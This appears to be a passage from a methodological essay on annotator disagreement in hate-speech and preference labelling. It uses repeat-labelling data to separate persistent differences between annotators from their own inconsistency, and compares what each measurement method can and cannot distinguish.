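If undecided people don't choose at random, even the average preference is in doubt. Suppose nobody cares which of two letters is better, but 60% pick whichever comes first. The result would look like a real preference for the first letter. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how people read pairs of AI responses before choosing one, found no bias towards the first or the second response (p = 0.593), so random choice may be a reasonable assumption for tasks like that. It also found that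 people who went back and forth between the responses at least twice were more likely to disagree with other annotators (p = 0.002). Such rereading looks like indecision, which suggests that some recorded preferences come from people who had no real preference.

### Disagreement with others minus disagreement with oneself

The most useful result for hate speech labels is a simple identity. It applies to any yes-or-no label, so let "hateful" be +1 and "not hateful" be −1. If two labels match, their product is +1, and if they differ, it is −1. The chance that they differ is therefore

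P(differ) = (1 − average product) / 2

When the labels come from two people chosen at random, they are independent and each averages *μ*, so their product averages *μ*²:

disagreement between people = (1 − *μ*²) / 2

When both labels come from the same person, each averages that person's own leaning *m*, so the product averages *m*². Across everyone, the average of *m*² is *μ*² + *τ*, by the definition of variance:

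disagreement within a person = (1 − *μ*² − *τ*) / 2

Subtracting one from the other leaves

disagreement between people − disagreement within a person = *τ* / 2

Whatever makes people inconsistent raises both kinds of disagreement equally and cancels out. What remains is half the variance in people's settled leanings.

Suppose half of all annotators call a text hateful 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Two random annotators disagree 50% of the time, and an annotator who labels the text twice gives different answers 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. The 32-point gap equals half the variance of the annotators' leanings (the probability of calling the text hateful minus the probability of not doing so), which are 0.8 and −0.8 and have a variance of 0.64.

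### The 2023 hate speech labels

The bilingual study by Abercrombie and colleagues, in which 22 people labelled the same texts at least two weeks apart, provides both of the numbers needed. Two people disagreed about a text 35.8% of the time, and people disagreed with their own earlier label 25.5% of the time. The gap is 10.3 points, so

persistent share = (35.8 − 25.5) / 35.8 = 10.3 / 35.8 ≈ 0.29

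About 29% of the disagreement between two annotators was persistent, and the other 71% was the kind that also appears when one person labels the same text twice. When people saw a text in the same language both times, they changed 27.7% of their labels, and the persistent share of disagreement was about 23%. For texts that switched language, the persistent share was about 35%.

The corresponding *τ* averages 0.206 across the texts. If a text splits people evenly, a typical annotator would then call it hateful about 73% or 27% of the time, which is a real leaning but far from a split into two groups that always give opposite labels.

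This calculation puts one team's figures into the other team's formula, and neither team published it. Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on simulated data. If a single item's persistent disagreement lies 0.1 from a threshold, their bound requires about 15,000 people to label the item twice, plus about 61,000 single labels, to establish with 95% confidence which side it falls on. The bound is cautious and fewer labels would usually be enough, but no project could collect anything close to that many for every comment. Averaging over the 96 texts is more practical, and the identity still holds for the average.

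### How far to trust the 29%

The calculation assumes that a person's two answers are independent draws from the same settled leaning. Memory of the earlier answers would violate this assumption and could only make the 29% persistent share too high. For example, if people repeated a remembered answer on a tenth of the texts, then without memory they would have changed about 28.3% of their labels instead of 25.5%, and the persistent share would be 21%. The true effect may be smaller, because two weeks is long enough to forget most of 96 short texts.

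A change in someone's standards has the opposite effect. If annotators became stricter between the two rounds, the formula would count the change as instability, even though their view was clear each time. Leaving out the participant who repeated only 20.0% of their earlier labels would raise average self-agreement to about 77% and the persistent share to as much as 36%.

The estimate is rough, since one of the 22 people affects it so much. Each extra percentage point of self-agreement raises the persistent share by nearly three points. Other annotators with longer instructions could easily produce a different figure.

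A second dataset gives a similar result. In the later study by Abercrombie and colleagues, annotators agreed with each other 66.7% of the time and with their own earlier labels 74.2% of the time, averaged over four tasks. The disagreement rates are therefore 33.3% and 25.8%, which makes the persistent share (33.3 − 25.8) / 33.3, or about 23%. The subtraction also works for tasks with more than two labels. But that study used different tasks and deliberately divisive texts, so the similarity may be partly coincidence.

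The other 71% isn't all carelessness either. The 2023 study required a yes-or-no answer, so some of the instability may come from annotators who couldn't tell and guessed. Two random guesses differ half the time, so guesses could make up anywhere from none of the labels to 2 × 25.5 = 51% of them. An "I can't tell" option would have narrowed this range.

### Persistent disagreement is not the same as values

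Saravanan and colleagues warn against treating the 29% as the part due to values. A stable leaning may reflect a person's lasting values, but it may also reflect a different scoring standard or understanding of the task.

The 29% includes stable differences in information, interpretation and taste. An American who doesn't know the word "jammy" will misjudge it today and again in two weeks. A belief that hate speech can't be about age can be just as stable, and a dislike of swearing may last a lifetime without having much to do with morality.

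The 71% includes some differences in values, because people torn between two values may answer differently on different days. Participants in the kidney experiments changed their answers to hard dilemmas even though they had all the facts in front of them.

Missing information can also make an annotator's labels inconsistent. An annotator who can't tell who wrote a comment may read it as a friend's teasing on one occasion and a stranger's sneer on another.

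The 29% is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of disagreement due to values, as two extreme cases show. If all annotators are torn between the same two moral principles and are equally likely to follow either, none of their disagreement is persistent, even though all of it is about values. If half the annotators know a slang word, half don't, and everyone always answers accordingly, all of the disagreement is persistent, but it comes from information rather than values.

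### Almost no error and mostly instability

The hand count and the repeated labels conflict less than they seem to, because the linguist looked for what might divide a tweet's readers, while the repeat study tested whether the same readers would give the same answers again. An obvious feature of a tweet can divide readers who are also unsure of their own answers.

Suppose half of all annotators call tweets with a mild swear word offensive 75% of the time, and the other half do so 25% of the time. Five random annotators would agree unanimously on such a tweet only about one time in 16, so it would nearly always end up in a collection of disputed tweets. A linguist reviewing it would reasonably attribute the disagreement to subjectivity because of the swear word. Yet two random annotators would disagree 50% of the time, and one annotator labeling the tweet twice would give different answers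 37.5% of the time, so only a quarter of the disagreement comes from persistent differences between annotators. If a dataset contained only such tweets, a linguist classifying the disagreements by hand would find no sloppy work, while a study that repeated the labeling with the same annotators would show that 75% of the disagreement came from their own inconsistency.

Unstable answers may also explain why the mix of causes in the hand count barely depends on how divided the workers were. Subjectivity was the main cause for 66% of the 3–2 splits and 67% of the 4–1 splits, although a lone dissenter might seem more likely to have misread the tweet. If each randomly chosen worker has an 80% chance of calling a certain tweet offensive, a panel of five will vote 5–0 in favour 33% of the time, 4–1 41% of the time and 3–2 20% of the time. The same tweet can land in any of the three groups by chance,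 so the groups will contain similar tweets.

Differences between the two datasets could also account for part of the gap. Sandri and colleagues studied tweets on hot political topics, where people may hold firmer views than on a mixed set of hateful and harmless texts. Someone who supports Black Lives Matter will probably react the same way every time to a tweet calling it a terrorist organisation. Nobody asked the workers to label those tweets again, so we can't check this.

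### What each method measures

Variance models fall somewhere between hand coding and repeats. In the offensiveness ratings that Maurer and colleagues reanalysed, lasting differences in annotators' average severity made up roughly a quarter of the variation in ratings of the same comment. This is close to the 29% for hate speech, but the two figures measure different things. An annotator may be lenient in general but harsh about jokes that mock their own religion. If they react that way every time, a repeat study counts the reaction as persistent, but a model without repeated labels can't distinguish it from noise. Maurer and colleagues list annotators' agreement with themselves among the things their analysis leaves out.

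Comparisons between groups can show that disagreement isn't purely random. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) compared agreement between English-speaking countries with agreement between randomly formed groups of the same annotators. Agreement between countries was 2.62 standard deviations below the average for random groups. This makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect. It also doesn't separate information from values, because people in different countries know different slang and follow different news, as well as having different values.

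| Method | What it measures | Example of a result | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider codes the disputed texts | features that might divide readers | 66% subjectivity, 0.5% sloppy work (Sandri and colleagues) | the annotators' real reasons from the coder's guesses |
| Annotators review their own disagreements | mistakes they admit to, and interpretations they accept | about a fifth error (*ToxiREX*) | noticing a mistake from giving way to a colleague |
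| Groups of annotators are compared | patterns that follow country or identity | countries agree less than random groups | a group's values from its knowledge |
| A multilevel model splits the variance | lasting differences in average severity | about a quarter of the variation within a comment | stable reactions to one comment from noise |
| The same people label again | everything that lasts from one occasion to the next | about 29% of pairwise disagreement, from the 2023 labels | values from stable differences of information, reading or taste |
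| Researchers add context | the effect of one missing piece of information | whole threads removed about 8% of disagreement (Ljubešić and colleagues) | values from information that is still missing |
| Researchers add guidelines | the effect of a shared rule | kappa of 0.78 instead of 0.15 (Röttger and colleagues) | a shared understanding from obedience |

The percentages in the table can't be added or subtracted because they come from different people, texts and questions and have different denominators. The hand count is a share of tweets, the repeat figure is a share of disagreeing pairs, and the model's figure is a share of variance in ratings. The hand-coded preference labels have the same limits as the tweets. *Judgment Sieve* came closest to separating uncertainty from disagreement in one sitting, but its ranges can't show whether an annotator would give the same range again.

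Combining two of these methods would give a much better estimate of how much disagreement comes from values. A team could ask people to label the same texts twice, several weeks apart, then give them the missing facts and a full definition of the label, ask for their own opinion under that definition, and repeat the two rounds. Suppose the gap between how often people disagree with each other and how often they disagree with their own earlier labels fell from ten points to six. If the gap stayed at ten in a comparison group that received nothing new, the four-point drop would reflect stable differences in information and interpretation. The remaining six points would mostly reflect values and taste, along with whatever people know from experience and can't get from a written note. Asking people why they changed their answers would help to distinguish those who were guessing from those who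 were torn.
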